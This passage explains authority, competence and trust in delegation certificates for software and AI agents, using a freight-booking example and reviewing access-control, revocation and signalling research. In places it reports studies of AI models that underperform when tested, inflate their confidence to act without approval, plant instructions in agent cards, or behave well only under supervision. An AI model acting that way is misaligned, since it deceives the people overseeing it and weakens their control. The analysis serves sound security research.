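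The formula is the same for both, but it is true for different reasons. The consulate's signature makes the visa valid, but the insurer's signature doesn't make a building a hospital, if "hospital" means a place with doctors and beds and not just a licence. Here the formula expresses the system designers' decision to accept the insurer's word. A could similarly adopt a rule giving a trade association "authority" over the statement that B can book shipments. A would then believe whatever the association signed about B, but the association could still be wrong.

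### Granting a right the issuer doesn't hold

Neither certificate in the chain gives M permission to book. M can let B use the account but can't use it personally, because c1 grants only the authority to create a permission. Many organisations want this separation. For example, the person who decides who can approve payments often shouldn't be able to approve them.

*Constrained Delegation*, by Bandmann, Dam and Firozabadi, describes a company that hires a contractor to manage access to its sensitive documents. The contractor must be able to give the company's customers and staff the right to read a document, following the company's policies, but must not be able to read the documents itself.

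Bandmann and colleagues explain why SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), an earlier certificate system, made it hard to let someone grant a right without also having it. SPKI attaches each right to a pair of cryptographic keys rather than to a named person or organisation. Anyone can generate a new pair, so a contractor with the right to grant access could grant it to a pair of its own. SPKI's designers concluded that whoever may pass on a permission should also have it, since forbidding them to use it would achieve nothing.

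*Constrained Delegation* addresses this by restricting who can be at the end of the chain. The company's certificate lets the contractor's staff pass the management of access among themselves, but only members of the company's own group can receive the right to read. If the two groups don't overlap, nobody at the contractor can use the certificate to get read access. A central server checks every delegation as it happens, so it needs accurate information about group membership. A corrupt contractor could still give access to an accomplice inside the company.

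More recently, Bucci, Caballero and Karp state in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that delegates may pass on all the authority they have but never more. This rule mostly doesn't conflict with M giving B a permission that M lacks, as long as permission and authority are separate, because M had the authority to create the permission and used only that. It does conflict in systems that represent every right as something the holder can both use and pass on. In such a system, the owner can't let M give B access without also letting M make bookings.

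### Two reasons to ask for a signature

A may encounter signed statements about B in two situations, and they answer different needs.

In one case, A has already chosen B and wants it to book on the manufacturer's carrier account. A gives B a signed credential authorising it to spend up to 5,000 dollars per booking. B presents this to the carrier, which checks it and gives B access to the account. The carrier learns that the manufacturer will be responsible for B's bookings up to that limit. It doesn't learn whether B is good at booking, and it has little reason to care, because the manufacturer owes it for the freight even if B sends the goods to the wrong port.

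In the other case, A hasn't chosen yet. A freight association has signed a statement that B passed its examination on customs forms. This is a competence credential and gives B no rights. A learns from it that the association makes this claim about B. To form a competence belief, A must still consider how well the association tested B and whether the examination covered shipments like A's.

| | A authorises B | An association vouches for B |
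|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A | The association |
| Relying party | The carrier | A |
| What the signature does | Creates a right | Supports a claim of fact |
| What the relying party learns | The account holder accepts B's bookings within a limit | The association claims that B has a certain skill |
| What it still doesn't know | Whether B is competent | Whether the claim is true, and whether B will do the job |
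| Who normally loses if B books badly | A, the issuer | A, the relying party |

As the last row shows, the carrier can accept A's word about B on a signature alone because A pays for B's mistakes. A can't rely on the association's signature in the same way unless the association also agrees to cover A's losses. In that case, the association would be taking on an obligation by signing, as well as reporting a fact.

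B might show A the same documents that it shows the carrier, which makes the two situations easy to confuse. Suppose B sends A copies of c1 and c2. A can conclude that B is allowed to use the shipping company's carrier account, which rules out lack of permission as a cause of failure. Whether A can also infer something about B's skill from M's decision depends on how M chooses agents, and c2 contains no information about that.

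### Delegation credentials for AI agents

AI agents now act for people in online services that weren't designed for agents. A user might ask an agent to book a holiday, which requires access to the user's calendar and a way to pay for flights. The user could paste a credit card number into the agent's instructions, but then only the agent's reliability would limit what it spent.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a delegation credential built on two established standards, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one online service limited access to their account at another. For example, a calendar service can read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way for an organisation, called an OpenID Provider, to confirm the person's identity and issue an ID token, a signed record that other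 services can check.

In the proposal, the user logs in to the provider, registers the agent there, and then signs a delegation token, which the agent presents to services. This token refers to the user's ordinary ID token and to an Agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and may describe its abilities, limitations and relationships to other systems. The delegation token sets the limits of the agent's task and should include an expiry date or an address where services can check whether it has been revoked.

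A service that verifies all three can tell that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent represents, and whether that person has allowed the action. It has to trust the OpenID Provider to have identified the user correctly. South and colleagues also consider using verifiable credentials, a standard for signed claims that two parties can check without a central provider. These reveal less about the user, since the agent can disclose only the claims a service needs. However, existing software supports them less well, particularly for renewing and revoking them.

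The proposal combines the two uses of a signature, creating a right with the delegation token and making claims of fact with the Agent-ID token. South and colleagues give a medical example that shows why a service might want both. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's credentials and receives all of a patient's records, including a video assessment by a specialist. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written records. It adds a standard warning that it didn't use all the available information, but the doctor overlooks the warning. The agent had valid permission throughout, but the portal also needed a statement of the agent's limitations so that it could ask for a person to review the video.

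They go too far in saying that mutual authentication lets agents trust one another's intentions and capabilities as well as their authority. In their example, a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent process a claim together. Authentication prevents an impostor from posing as the hospital, but it wouldn't prevent the real hospital from inflating its bill.

Setting the limits is also difficult because people like to describe tasks in ordinary language, and a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things to different readers. South and colleagues recommend that a language model translate such instructions into precise rules about which files or services the agent can use, and that the user approve the rules before conventional software enforces them. The rules still apply if someone tricks the agent or if it has aims of its own. They limit the damage from misuse without making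 misuse less likely, much as a lower credit limit would reduce the 200 that A stands to lose in the earlier example.

### Authority when signing and authority when acting

Even a perfect credential describes the situation when someone signed it, and an agent may act on it hours or months later. In an editor's draft of a threat model for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that develops digital identity standards, Bucci, Caballero and Karp compare this problem to a well-known software flaw called "time of check to time of use". In that flaw, a program checks that a file is safe, someone replaces the file, and the program opens the replacement. With delegated authority, a service checks a right at login or when it issues a credential, but the right changes before the agent acts.

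The simplest case is slow revocation. M revokes c2 at noon, B books a container at half past twelve, and the carrier doesn't hear about the revocation until one o'clock. Bucci and colleagues use the term "ghost execution" for a case in which nobody revokes the credential, although the reason for it has gone. Suppose A authorises B until the end of June to book ten containers for a customer, and the customer cancels in May. B's credential hasn't expired and its bookings are within the limits, so the carrier still accepts them. Renewing credentials doesn't help, because software can refresh an access token overnight without anyone asking whether the task still makes sense.

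*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this process "authorization decay" and notes that a call may be valid as the first step of a task but invalid as the fiftieth. An expiry date only partly solves this problem, because the credential may remain valid after the task ends or expire before the task is finished.

Bucci and colleagues also consider what happens when the person behind an agent can no longer supervise it. Someone who authorises an agent to manage their finances may later have a stroke or develop dementia. An ordinary system would keep accepting their instructions and would let the agent continue. Bucci and colleagues propose that systems monitor whether the person can still supervise the agent. If the person seems impaired, the system would accept no new instructions and restrict the agent to actions the person had approved in advance for that situation.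 They acknowledge that they don't settle who should decide when a person counts as impaired.

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in three deployed AI agent products. In five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, and the approval had never covered what the agent did. Published advisories aren't a representative sample, but these suggest that checking whether an approval is still current would catch only a minority of the failures, so a service must also check that the approval covers the exact action.

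Santos-Grueiro also tested whether the agents could handle the problem themselves, giving five language models tasks and a statement of the authorisation rule. When a timely notice told them that an approval had changed, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised effects, and the other two avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly completed the tasks with unauthorised effects, even when they could have looked up the change. This favours putting the check in the service that carries out the action, as Santos-Grueiro's design does. The service requires a complete and current justification at the moment the action takes effect.

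### Checking again at each transaction

The company ChainIT has designed a payment protocol on this principle. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), written by executives of the company, presents the protocol's architecture and a worked example, but no results from its use. The protocol keeps a permanent record of who granted an agent what authority, but that record alone doesn't entitle the agent to do anything. For each payment, the system checks whether the authority is still valid and, if it is, issues a credential that works once, for that payment only.

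In the example, a company, Acme, lets its finance director, Jane, approve payments of up to 100,000 dollars, but those above 25,000 need a second approver. Jane may also delegate a smaller authority to a purchasing agent, which can pay approved cloud-services vendors up to 5,000 dollars at a time and 25,000 a month. The agent can't delegate further.

The agent receives an invoice for 3,800 dollars from an established vendor and proposes to pay it. The system computes a digest of the payment, a short code that changes if anyone alters the payee, the amount or another important detail. It sets aside 3,800 dollars of the agent's monthly allowance and issues a single-use credential. Before sending the money, the payment service computes the digest again from its own instructions and compares the two. Ten conditions must hold at that point, including that the agent's authority is valid, the information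 about its status is recent enough, and the credential is unused.

Later the agent has 5,000 dollars of its allowance left and submits two payments of 4,000 at the same moment. The system sets aside the money for a payment before letting it through, so one succeeds and the other fails. If it only compared each payment with the balance, both would pass. When the agent proposes paying 50,000 dollars to a new vendor, Jane and a second approver must both approve that exact payment. Their approval doesn't raise the agent's limits for the next one.

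In the 2001 calculus, B could keep booking after the owner revoked M's authority, because M had held it when signing. Blackburn and colleagues instead make delegated authority depend on the company's current records, so if Acme withdrew Jane's right to delegate, the agent's next payment should fail. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI agents, in which revoking a credential invalidates every credential derived from it.

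Rechecking a whole chain for each action can be slow. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a shortcut. The system gives an agent's authority a version number, which increases whenever the agent's effective authority changes. Each authorised action carries the number that was current when the system approved it. If that number is out of date when the agent tries to act, the service rejects the authorisation and the agent must request a new one.

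None of these methods can eliminate the gap entirely. A service can combine the check and the action into a single step, so that nothing changes between them, but it still can't act on a revocation it hasn't received. Bucci and Lu describe this race between revoking and acting as unavoidable and want organisations to decide in advance whether actions already under way may finish. The ChainIT protocol lets services rely on a recent status report for low-risk payments and requires a live check for high-risk ones. If the report may be up to ten minutes old, a revoked agent might be able to keep making low-risk payments for another ten minutes.

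The law may also protect someone who relied on authority that had already ended. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that revocation ends an agent's actual authority but, at common law, may not end its ostensible authority, which is the authority it appears to have because of how its principal presented it. If the shipping company told A that B could take orders and then revoked B's authority without telling A, the company could still be bound by an order that A placed in good faith, even though B no longer had actual authority to accept it.

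If checks are too frequent, people start approving requests without reading them, or give the agent broad permission to avoid being asked again. Bucci and colleagues therefore recommend stricter checks for actions with greater consequences, and ChainIT's limits do this by involving a person only when the agent exceeds them. Blackburn and colleagues concede that an authorised person may still approve a fraudulent invoice, and that an attacker who takes over a legitimate agent may be able to use its key. In either case, the payment could meet all ten conditions.

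## When does a certificate let an agent stop assessing competence?

M may have given B permission to book freight because B is good at it. If so, A can learn something about B's skill from c2, the certificate that M signed. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A careful issuer grants authority for a task only to agents that can do it.
2. A careful issuer has granted B authority for this task.
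3. So B can probably do it.

"Authority" here includes a simple permission like B's. The skill that A infers in this way is *implicit* competence, since nobody has stated it.

Even careful issuers make mistakes, so the conclusion is weaker than what the premises literally imply, which is that B is certainly able. How much A learns from the certificate depends on how often issuers are wrong.

### Reasons for granting authority

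An issuer will screen agents well only if it has a reason to and knows how. The shipping company has a reason, because it owes the carrier for whatever B books, but M, who signs for the company, may lose nothing personally.

M may also be a poor judge of competence. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), which sets out a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, points out that an agent may have the ability and permission to do something without knowing enough to judge whether other agents can do it. M could be an expert in freight and not know how to test booking software.

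Many issuers grant authority for reasons unrelated to skill. A company may let every department head approve payments because of their rank. M might let all the company's agents book freight because handling requests one at a time takes too long. These policies can be sensible, but a certificate M issued for convenience looks the same as one M issued after a week of tests.

A can check most of the second premise by tracing the certificates back to the owner of the account. A must also check that B isn't presenting another agent's credential. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents with different owners, prevents this by binding each signed credential to one agent's identifier. But neither check shows whether the issuer was careful.

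### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule gives the chance that B is competent once A has seen the certificate:

```
                               P(certified | competent) × P(competent)
P(competent | certified) = ───────────────────────────────────────────────
                               P(certified | competent) × P(competent)
                             + P(certified | incompetent) × P(incompetent)

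Careful issuer:   0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9
Lax issuer:       0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6
```

Before seeing the certificate, A gives B a 0.5 chance of being competent. Of 100 agents like B, 50 are competent. The careful issuer certifies 45 of the competent agents and 5 of the others, so its certificate raises the chance to 0.9 (45 of 50). The lax issuer, which grants authority for rank or convenience, certifies the same 45 competent agents but also 30 incompetent ones, so its certificate raises the chance only to 0.6 (45 of 75).

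How strongly a certificate indicates competence depends on how much more likely the issuer is to certify a competent agent than an incompetent one. The careful issuer is nine times as likely to certify a competent agent as an incompetent one, and the lax issuer only one and a half times as likely. A certificate from an issuer that certified everyone would provide no evidence. A's confidence should also depend on how common competent agents are. If only one agent in ten were competent, an agent certified by the careful issuer would still have only a 50% chance of being competent.

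A therefore relies on a belief about the issuer's screening instead of a belief about B. This can help because A can reuse what it knows about an issuer. Suppose A has already hired 40 agents that M authorised, and 36 proved able. If M chose B in the same way, A can put the chance that B is able at about 0.9 without having dealt with B. If A knows nothing about M and thinks M equally likely to be careful or lax, the chance is 0.72.

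Additional issuers can help. *Beyond DNS* (2025), a design for an index of AI agents and their signed credentials, lets users accept only issuers on their own list or require at least two independent audits. Certificates from two careful issuers would raise A's estimate from 0.5 to about 0.99 if each issuer tested B separately, but only to 0.9 if the second copied the first one's decision.

Accepting certificates from more issuers can also make a certificate weaker evidence of competence, because B chooses which ones to show. Suppose A accepts a certificate from any of ten careful issuers. If their mistakes are independent, an incompetent agent that applies to all ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one certificate, which it can show without mentioning the refusals. A competent agent is almost sure to get one, so after seeing a single certificate, A should put the probability that B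 is competent at about 0.61, hardly higher than after seeing one from the lax issuer.

### When another test isn't worth its cost

The estimate at which A can stop assessing B depends on what A would do with more information. With the earlier payoffs, a success is worth 100, an honest failure loses 40 and a misuse loses 200. Suppose a competent agent succeeds in 95% of attempts and an incompetent one in 20%, and that A puts d at 0.8 with or without a certificate. Hiring a competent agent is then worth 34.4 on average, and hiring an incompetent one −49.6.

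Suppose A can pay for a trial that would show for certain whether B is competent. The trial is worth the amount by which it raises A's expected payoff.

| B's certificate | Chance that B is competent | Value of hiring B untested | Most A should pay for the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | −7.6 (A declines) | 17.2 |
| From the lax issuer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 19.8 |
| From the careful issuer | 0.9 | 26.0 | 5.0 |

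If the trial costs 10, A should accept the careful issuer's certificate and skip the trial. The lax issuer's certificate makes the trial worth slightly more than it was without any certificate, because A would have turned B down before and would now narrowly choose to hire B, with a 40% chance that B is incompetent.

Skipping the trial suits small, one-off jobs. If every gain and loss were ten times as large, the trial would be worth 50 even with the careful issuer's certificate. One trial can also inform many jobs, so a delegator that plans to use B for years has more reason to test it than one with a single crate to send.

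### An older meaning of "ability"

Certificates in agent systems often concern an "ability" unrelated to skill. In *Developing Secure Agent Systems Using Delegation Based Trust Management*, Kagal, Finin and Joshi (2002) designed security for open systems, where agents often deal with strangers. They argued that a stranger's identity is uninformative, so a service should use the stranger's credentials to decide what to allow. Credentials are signed statements of the stranger's properties, such as membership of an organisation or a recommendation.

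In their system, an "ability" is a right of access. One example is an alarm service open only to members of AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence. An agent sends its membership certificate to the service, which asks another agent it trusts to verify the certificate. If the certificate is valid, the agent may use the alarm, but nobody has checked whether the agent knows how to use it.

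In this design, a platform that admits an agent gives it a short-lived "trust certificate" so that the platform's services needn't examine all the agent's credentials again at each request. The certificate lasts longer if the agent has a better reputation on the platform. But it replaces only the checks on the agent's rights.

Kagal and colleagues discuss competence mainly when describing other people's work. They describe directories in which agents listed the services they offered, under a standard set by the organization FIPA. The standard didn't say how to check the entries, so a malicious agent could advertise a service that didn't exist. Kagal and colleagues require a signature on each entry. The signature identifies the agent behind a false description but doesn't reveal that the description is false.

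In a proposal by Mass and Shehory, an agent B collects certificates of its capability and performance from past clients. There is no central authority. A client counts as a credible issuer if it can produce enough certificates from other issuers to satisfy A, the agent reading them. The certificates give A evidence of B's skill, but A must then judge B's clients and whoever vouches for them. A dishonest agent could invent a circle of satisfied clients, so A's policy should require the chain of certificates to reach an issuer that A already trusts.

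### Competence credentials

With a competence credential, A no longer has to guess why the issuer signed. *AgentDID* (2026) gives a sample credential for an AI agent, with an overall score of 0.785 out of 1 on a set of tests called AgentBench and scores by skill, from 0.68 for working with an operating system to 0.89 for lateral thinking. It also identifies the test version and a full report. A could see at once that none of the tests involved freight. With c2, A would have to ask M what the company had tested, if anything.

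Tomašev and colleagues use such credentials at several stages of delegation. The delegator specifies which certifications a delegate must have. Agents then bid for the task, and the delegator checks their digital certificates for the right skills before choosing one. An agent's reputation becomes a portfolio of credentials for particular kinds of work, such as a reputable consortium's credential for translating legal documents. After each successful job, the delegator signs a receipt recording what the agent did, when, and to what specification.

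They don't expect credentials to replace assessment. Their delegator also checks the agent's current state, including its workload, remaining budget and how much of its working memory is full. They also cite experiments in which AI models could detect that they were being tested or deliberately underperformed. A test score records how an agent performed while being tested, and the agent may do better or worse on an ordinary job.

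Some credentials can be mistaken for evidence of competence even though they contain no test results. In *InterSAGE*, an agent's signed "manifests" list the software modules it uses for particular skills and the permissions those modules need. *InterSAGE* claims that the manifests carry the same guarantees as the agent's identity. They do guarantee which modules the agent has, but a module for filling in customs forms may still make mistakes.

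An implicit credential can be better than an explicit one. An examiner may write a detailed report on B and lose nothing if it is wrong, whereas a company that lets B spend its money could lose some of it if it has misjudged B. If A knows that the company chose B carefully for this kind of work, the company's permission could be stronger evidence than the examiner's report.

### The agent's own account

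The easiest evidence to get is what an agent claims about itself. In A2A (Agent2Agent), an open standard that lets AI agents work together, each agent publishes an "agent card" at a predictable web address. The card lists the agent's skills, each with a name, a description and sample requests. The publisher can also sign the card.

*We Have All the Cards* (2026) points out that a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims about capabilities, or even instructions intended to influence the program choosing a delegate. By Bayes' rule, a claim that incompetent agents can make as easily as competent ones is almost no evidence of competence. If every competent agent and 95% of incompetent ones listed freight booking as a skill, finding it on B's card would raise the chance that B is competent from 0.5 to 0.51.

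Agents can also be wrong about themselves without intending to deceive. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete, so their predictions could still help a delegator choose between tasks. On tasks with many steps, several of the most advanced models became more overconfident as they progressed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling success from failure in advance, although Claude models did improve.

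A delegator could correct for an agent's overconfidence if it were always the same size. But *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows that incentives can change how much an agent exaggerates. The agents in the paper must report their confidence before they act. They earn more reward when their reports are more accurate, but they also gain from acting without human approval.

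Suppose B has a 0.7 chance of success, but A lets agents act alone only if they report at least 0.8. If the penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the error, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 adds 0.01 to B's expected penalty. B gains by exaggerating if acting alone is worth more than this added penalty. If acting alone is worth 0.04, all agents with a true chance between 0.6 and 0.8 do best by reporting exactly 0.8. A can't tell these agents apart, and most of them fall well short of 0.8.

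Training that rewards both accuracy and autonomy can produce the same exaggeration without the agent planning to deceive. Lovén and colleagues confirmed their predictions in an experiment with 540 configurations, then repeated the result with two more families of AI models. They also show that the number of observations needed to detect an exaggeration grows at least with the inverse square of its size, so one half as large takes about four times as many jobs to detect. An outside examiner that gains nothing from B's approval doesn't have the same reason to exaggerate.

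### TrustR

Chandrasekharan proposes making self-description reliable by building agents that can't misdescribe themselves. He argues that a dog's wagging tail is a dependable sign of friendliness, unlike a stranger's smile, because people can express one thing while intending another. He calls this difference between expression and intention the "representational gap". An agent's own promise of honesty can't close the gap, so he thinks certification must normally come from a third party.

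Chandrasekharan's model for a solution is the police officer's uniform. A passer-by may trust an armed man in a marketplace if he is in uniform, but would want much more evidence if he weren't. The uniform works because officers have to earn it and misusing it carries heavy penalties. Chandrasekharan wanted a programming language to do a similar job for software agents, and sketched an imaginary one called TrustR.

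A programmer using TrustR would choose a role for each agent, such as buyer or seller. The role consists of certain competences and the domain in which the agent can use them. The idea comes from human resources, where managers break a job down into the skills it needs. A phone-buying agent, for example, has the competence to buy and a formal vocabulary, or "ontology", for phones.

The compiler, the program that turns the programmer's code into a working agent, puts the role and the agent's messages together. The agent can advertise itself with a special message called a "claim", in any of the usual agent languages, but the content must match its role. In his example, an agent built as a priest can claim to be a priest but can't claim the skills of a buyer. Adapted to the freight example, a claim might look like this:

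```
(claim
    :sender      B
    :receiver    A
    :role        booker
    :ontology    freight
    :language    TrustR
    :compilerID  1234)
```

The claim is binding because the last line, the compiler ID, identifies the copy of the compiler that made the agent, and through it the machine and its owner. If B turned out to be incompetent or malicious, other agents could at least block everything made on that machine. Chandrasekharan reports that the idea caused some consternation among programmers. He defends it by comparing them to doctors and architects, who answer for their work under their own names and gain respect when it is good.

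TrustR still relies on an issuer, which is the compiler. The compiler determines which agents can claim to book freight, so A's trust in the claim depends on how good the compiler's booking role is. If the role includes well-tested booking software, the claim is strong evidence of B's competence. If the role only labels code that the programmer wrote, A learns what B is for but not how well B books freight. The ID in the sample message is just a number that another agent could copy, so a working version would also need a way to prove where an agent came from.

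Chandrasekharan admits that the scheme fits learning agents badly. When an agent learns, its competence changes, so its role and claims should change too. If the language lets the agent revise its claims, the guarantee weakens and the original problem returns. Otherwise, the claims become out of date.

He suggests keeping an agent's skills fixed and letting it learn only about new domains. For example, an agent that translates between two vocabularies could learn a third. But this fails when learning means adding to a vocabulary, so he proposes dividing each vocabulary among several agents and allowing each to update only its own part. That would limit the damage from bad learning without certifying what an agent had learned.

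The restriction to fixed roles is a greater problem for agents built on language models. Their skills come mostly from training, and people use them because they can attempt almost any task. Chandrasekharan acknowledges that TrustR would rule out such a "free agent", though he thinks giving an agent several roles would help.

### Proof instead of an issuer

Another approach replaces the issuer's word with a mathematical proof. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) developed "proof-carrying code" for operating systems that have to run programs from untrusted sources. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and the program comes with a formal proof that its code obeys the policy. The system checks the proof before it runs the program. It can do this quickly, without using cryptography or consulting anyone else (Necula, *Proof-Carrying Code*).

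The early system enforced limits on which parts of the computer's memory a program could read, write or execute. Appel and Felten (2001) later showed how to state and prove a wide variety of other security policies. In each case the host no longer has to trust the programmer, because it can verify that the program stays within the limits.

Chandrasekharan regards TrustR as closely related to proof-carrying code, but he argues that proof-carrying code works only for safety, such as showing that a visiting program won't exceed its share of resources. He wrote that no proofs existed for cases where one agent wants to delegate to another or learn from it. He also thinks that running the program in a closed test environment, another common safety measure, is of little use for delegation, because the delegator has to hand over almost all control.

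He doesn't explain why such proofs are missing, but the freight example suggests a reason. Whether a program ever writes outside its own memory depends on its code and the machine, but a shipment's arrival also depends on carriers, ports and customs officers, which a proof about B's code can't cover. A would also need B's code to check the proof, but B runs on another company's computers.

His claim is too broad for tasks whose result A can define exactly. If A wants a mathematical proof, it can check whatever B sends back, even if it doubts B's skill. Tomašev and colleagues say that such tasks allow "trustless" delegation, and they recommend dividing a difficult task into parts until the delegator can verify the result of each. A then has less need to assess B's competence beforehand, but it still loses the time spent on a failed attempt. If goods must leave on Friday and A finds out on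 Thursday night that B's booking is invalid, it may have too little time to arrange another.

### Conditions for relying on a certificate

When A can't verify the result in advance, it may still rely on a certificate, provided that several conditions hold.

The issuer must have judged B on the kind of task A wants done. Suppose M chose B for its record with furniture, but c2 lets B book any freight. B would then have permission to book a refrigerated container of vaccines but might not know how to keep them cold. Records of past success have the same weakness. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as B1 did when it attempted only the 60 easiest jobs. A should therefore check what the jobs were as well as how many succeeded.

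The judgement must also be recent enough. If customs officials introduce a new form in May, B's permission still lasts until the end of June, but B may no longer be able to complete a booking. An issuer chooses when a right expires, but changes in the work determine how long a test of skill stays useful. Kagal and colleagues vary the life of their trust certificates with an agent's reputation. It would make more sense to vary the life of a competence certificate with how quickly the work changes.

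B must still be the same, in the respects that matter, as when it was certified. B could pass an examination with an expensive language model, and its owner could then switch it to a cheaper one. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) addresses this with a certificate that records the model's provider, name and version. The certificate also contains a digest of the agent's list of skills, including their versions and permissions. The system allows access only if the agent's current digest matches the certified one.

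Even this check can miss a change. The digest depends on the code of tools whose source is public, but only on the public description of closed tools, such as the name and version. If a supplier changed how its closed freight calculator worked but left the description alone, B's certificate would still match. Changes to an agent's memories don't affect the digest either, so an agent doesn't need a new certificate every time it remembers something. But this means B could pass the check after storing a wrong rule about customs duties.

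Finally, the issuer should lose something when it certifies a bad agent. Suppose the freight association charges each agent for its examination, pays its examiners a fee for every pass, and bears none of the cost of failed shipments. It could be honest about the questions it asked and still make them too easy. The shipping company has better incentives because it pays for B's mistakes, but the person who signs needs those incentives too. If M's bonus depends on how quickly the company's agents start work, M has a reason to approve them all.

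## Why does disposition stay uncertain between peers that hold valid certificates?

Suppose M recently tested B on freight like A's and certified it, B's software hasn't changed since, and M loses money when it certifies a bad agent. A can reasonably stop assessing B's skill, but it still doesn't know whether B will make the booking.

The certificate establishes what B is permitted to do, but what B does depends on its goals, its other orders and what it stands to gain. On 20 April, B's permission to use the carrier account is valid and a ship has one container slot left. A's order arrived first, but another customer offers twice the fee for the slot. B has the permission and competence to book the slot for either customer, and the carrier would accept either booking, so the higher offer has changed only B's willingness to serve A.

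Ability usually carries over from one client to another. If B can fill in customs forms for the shipping company, it can fill them in for A, and it will probably still be able to next week. B's willingness to do so can differ between two clients on the same morning. This is only a difference of degree, since skill can change suddenly when an owner replaces an agent's language model, and some firms deal honestly with everyone for decades. But A usually has more reason to expect B's skill to last than to expect its willingness to last.

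### Could the issuer screen for willingness too?

M might reply that it considered both B's skill and its good faith. Before giving B access to the account, M could have given B a month of small jobs and rejected any agent that dropped orders or leaked customers' details. If A can infer B's skill from M's decision, it seems A can infer B's good faith in the same way.

The reply is partly right, because M's trial is evidence of B's conduct, but M observed how B treats the shipping company. Suppose B tried on 95% of M's jobs. B might be conscientious with everyone, or it might have tried because M could read its logs and switch it off. If A considers these explanations equally likely, and expects an agent of the second kind to try on only half of a stranger's jobs, its estimate of d is 0.725. With c at 0.95 and the payoffs used earlier, hiring B is worth about 12 per job, compared with about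 78 if B treated A as it treats M. If two thirds of such agents behaved well only under supervision, A would lose about 10 per job by hiring one.

An issuer could do better by observing how B treats clients that have no power over B. The certificate would then summarize B's reputation, and A would have to ask whether B's reasons for treating those clients well also apply to A.

M and A differ because M works inside B's organisation. When a program delegates part of its work to a subagent in the same system, whoever grants the authority also controls the software that enforces it. If the spending limit is 5,000 dollars, the system blocks a 6,000-dollar booking, whatever the subagent is trying to do. Between organisations, the delegator can grant authority, but the delegate's own company runs the delegate, has its own rules and incentives, and may interpret the task differently. The carrier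 can still enforce A's spending limit, but neither A nor the carrier can make B start work, put A's order ahead of a better-paid one, or keep A's customer list private.

### Hidden motives and copied signs

Gambetta and the economist Michael Bacharach later studied what a delegator needs to know about another agent's motives. In their account, which Chandrasekharan summarises, trust is a belief about the other agent's payoffs. They distinguish "raw" payoffs, which reflect only the agent's narrow interests, from "all-in" payoffs, which reflect everything that moves it to act.

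Suppose B earns 10 for an honest booking and 60 if it takes the order and sells the customer's details. On these raw payoffs, B would cheat. But if B's owner has designed it to treat a betrayal as a loss of 80, the all-in payoff from cheating is −20, so B makes the honest booking. Trusting B's disposition means believing that its all-in payoffs favour the honest booking. In people, the difference between raw and all-in payoffs comes from qualities such as virtues, internalised norms and character.

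A can't observe these qualities, so it looks for signs of them. An opportunist that knows this has a reason to display the same signs, so A must also decide whether to trust the signs. Bacharach and Gambetta call this a secondary problem of trust. In their example, a wicked uncle can smile to seem kind as easily as a kind uncle smiles because he is kind. Much of what B can show A has the same weakness, including a polite acceptance message and a published privacy policy.

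Cryptography prevents B from forging M's signature on a certificate, but an agent that plans to misuse A's order can get a genuine certificate on the same terms as an honest agent. Chandrasekharan argues that certification is reliable because an agent must spend resources to get it, as a peacock must to grow its tail. Good and bad candidates may have to spend the same amount on a certificate, though, which isn't true of the tail. If every agent pays a fee of 20 and expects only one job, an honest agent loses 10 overall and a dishonest one gains 40, so the fee would drive out the honest agents.

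### When a sign is too costly to copy

A sign is reliable evidence of a hidden quality if only agents with that quality benefit from giving it. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, state exactly when this holds for one such quality, an interest in future business. Their "long-term" agents expect to deal with the same partner many times. "Short-term" agents don't, so they do better by betraying the partner straight away.

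Let R be what the delegate gets from one honest job, T what it gets from a betrayal, and P what it gets if nobody hires it. Let δ be the chance that a long-term agent will have another job after each one. Its honest jobs are then worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A sign that costs s separates the two types if

```
R / (1 − δ) − P   >   s   >   T − P
```

The left side is what a long-term agent gains from being trusted, and the right side is what a short-term agent gains from one betrayal. With R at 10, T at 60, P at 0 and δ at 0.9, a sign works if it costs between 60 and 100. B might spend 80 on connecting its software to A's ordering system, a link it can't use with anyone else. A long-term agent would gain 20 overall, but a short-term agent would lose 20. Przepiorka and Diekmann give the more familiar example of a used-car dealer who can't afford to offer a three-year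 guarantee because the cars are faulty.

A sign that is good evidence for a small order, such as a crate of chairs, may be worthless for a larger one, such as a container of phones. If B could gain 150 by abusing an order from A, a short-term agent in B's position could pay for the link and still come out 70 ahead. Even a long-term agent would prefer 150 at once to honest business worth 100.

Asking for a sign can also leave the two sides worse off overall. In the model, both sides earn R from an honest job. If A loses 200 when betrayed, A should trust unknown agents without a sign once more than two thirds of them are long-term. A would still prefer that they all give one, because that would keep out the cheats, but the two sides together lose more on the signs than they save.

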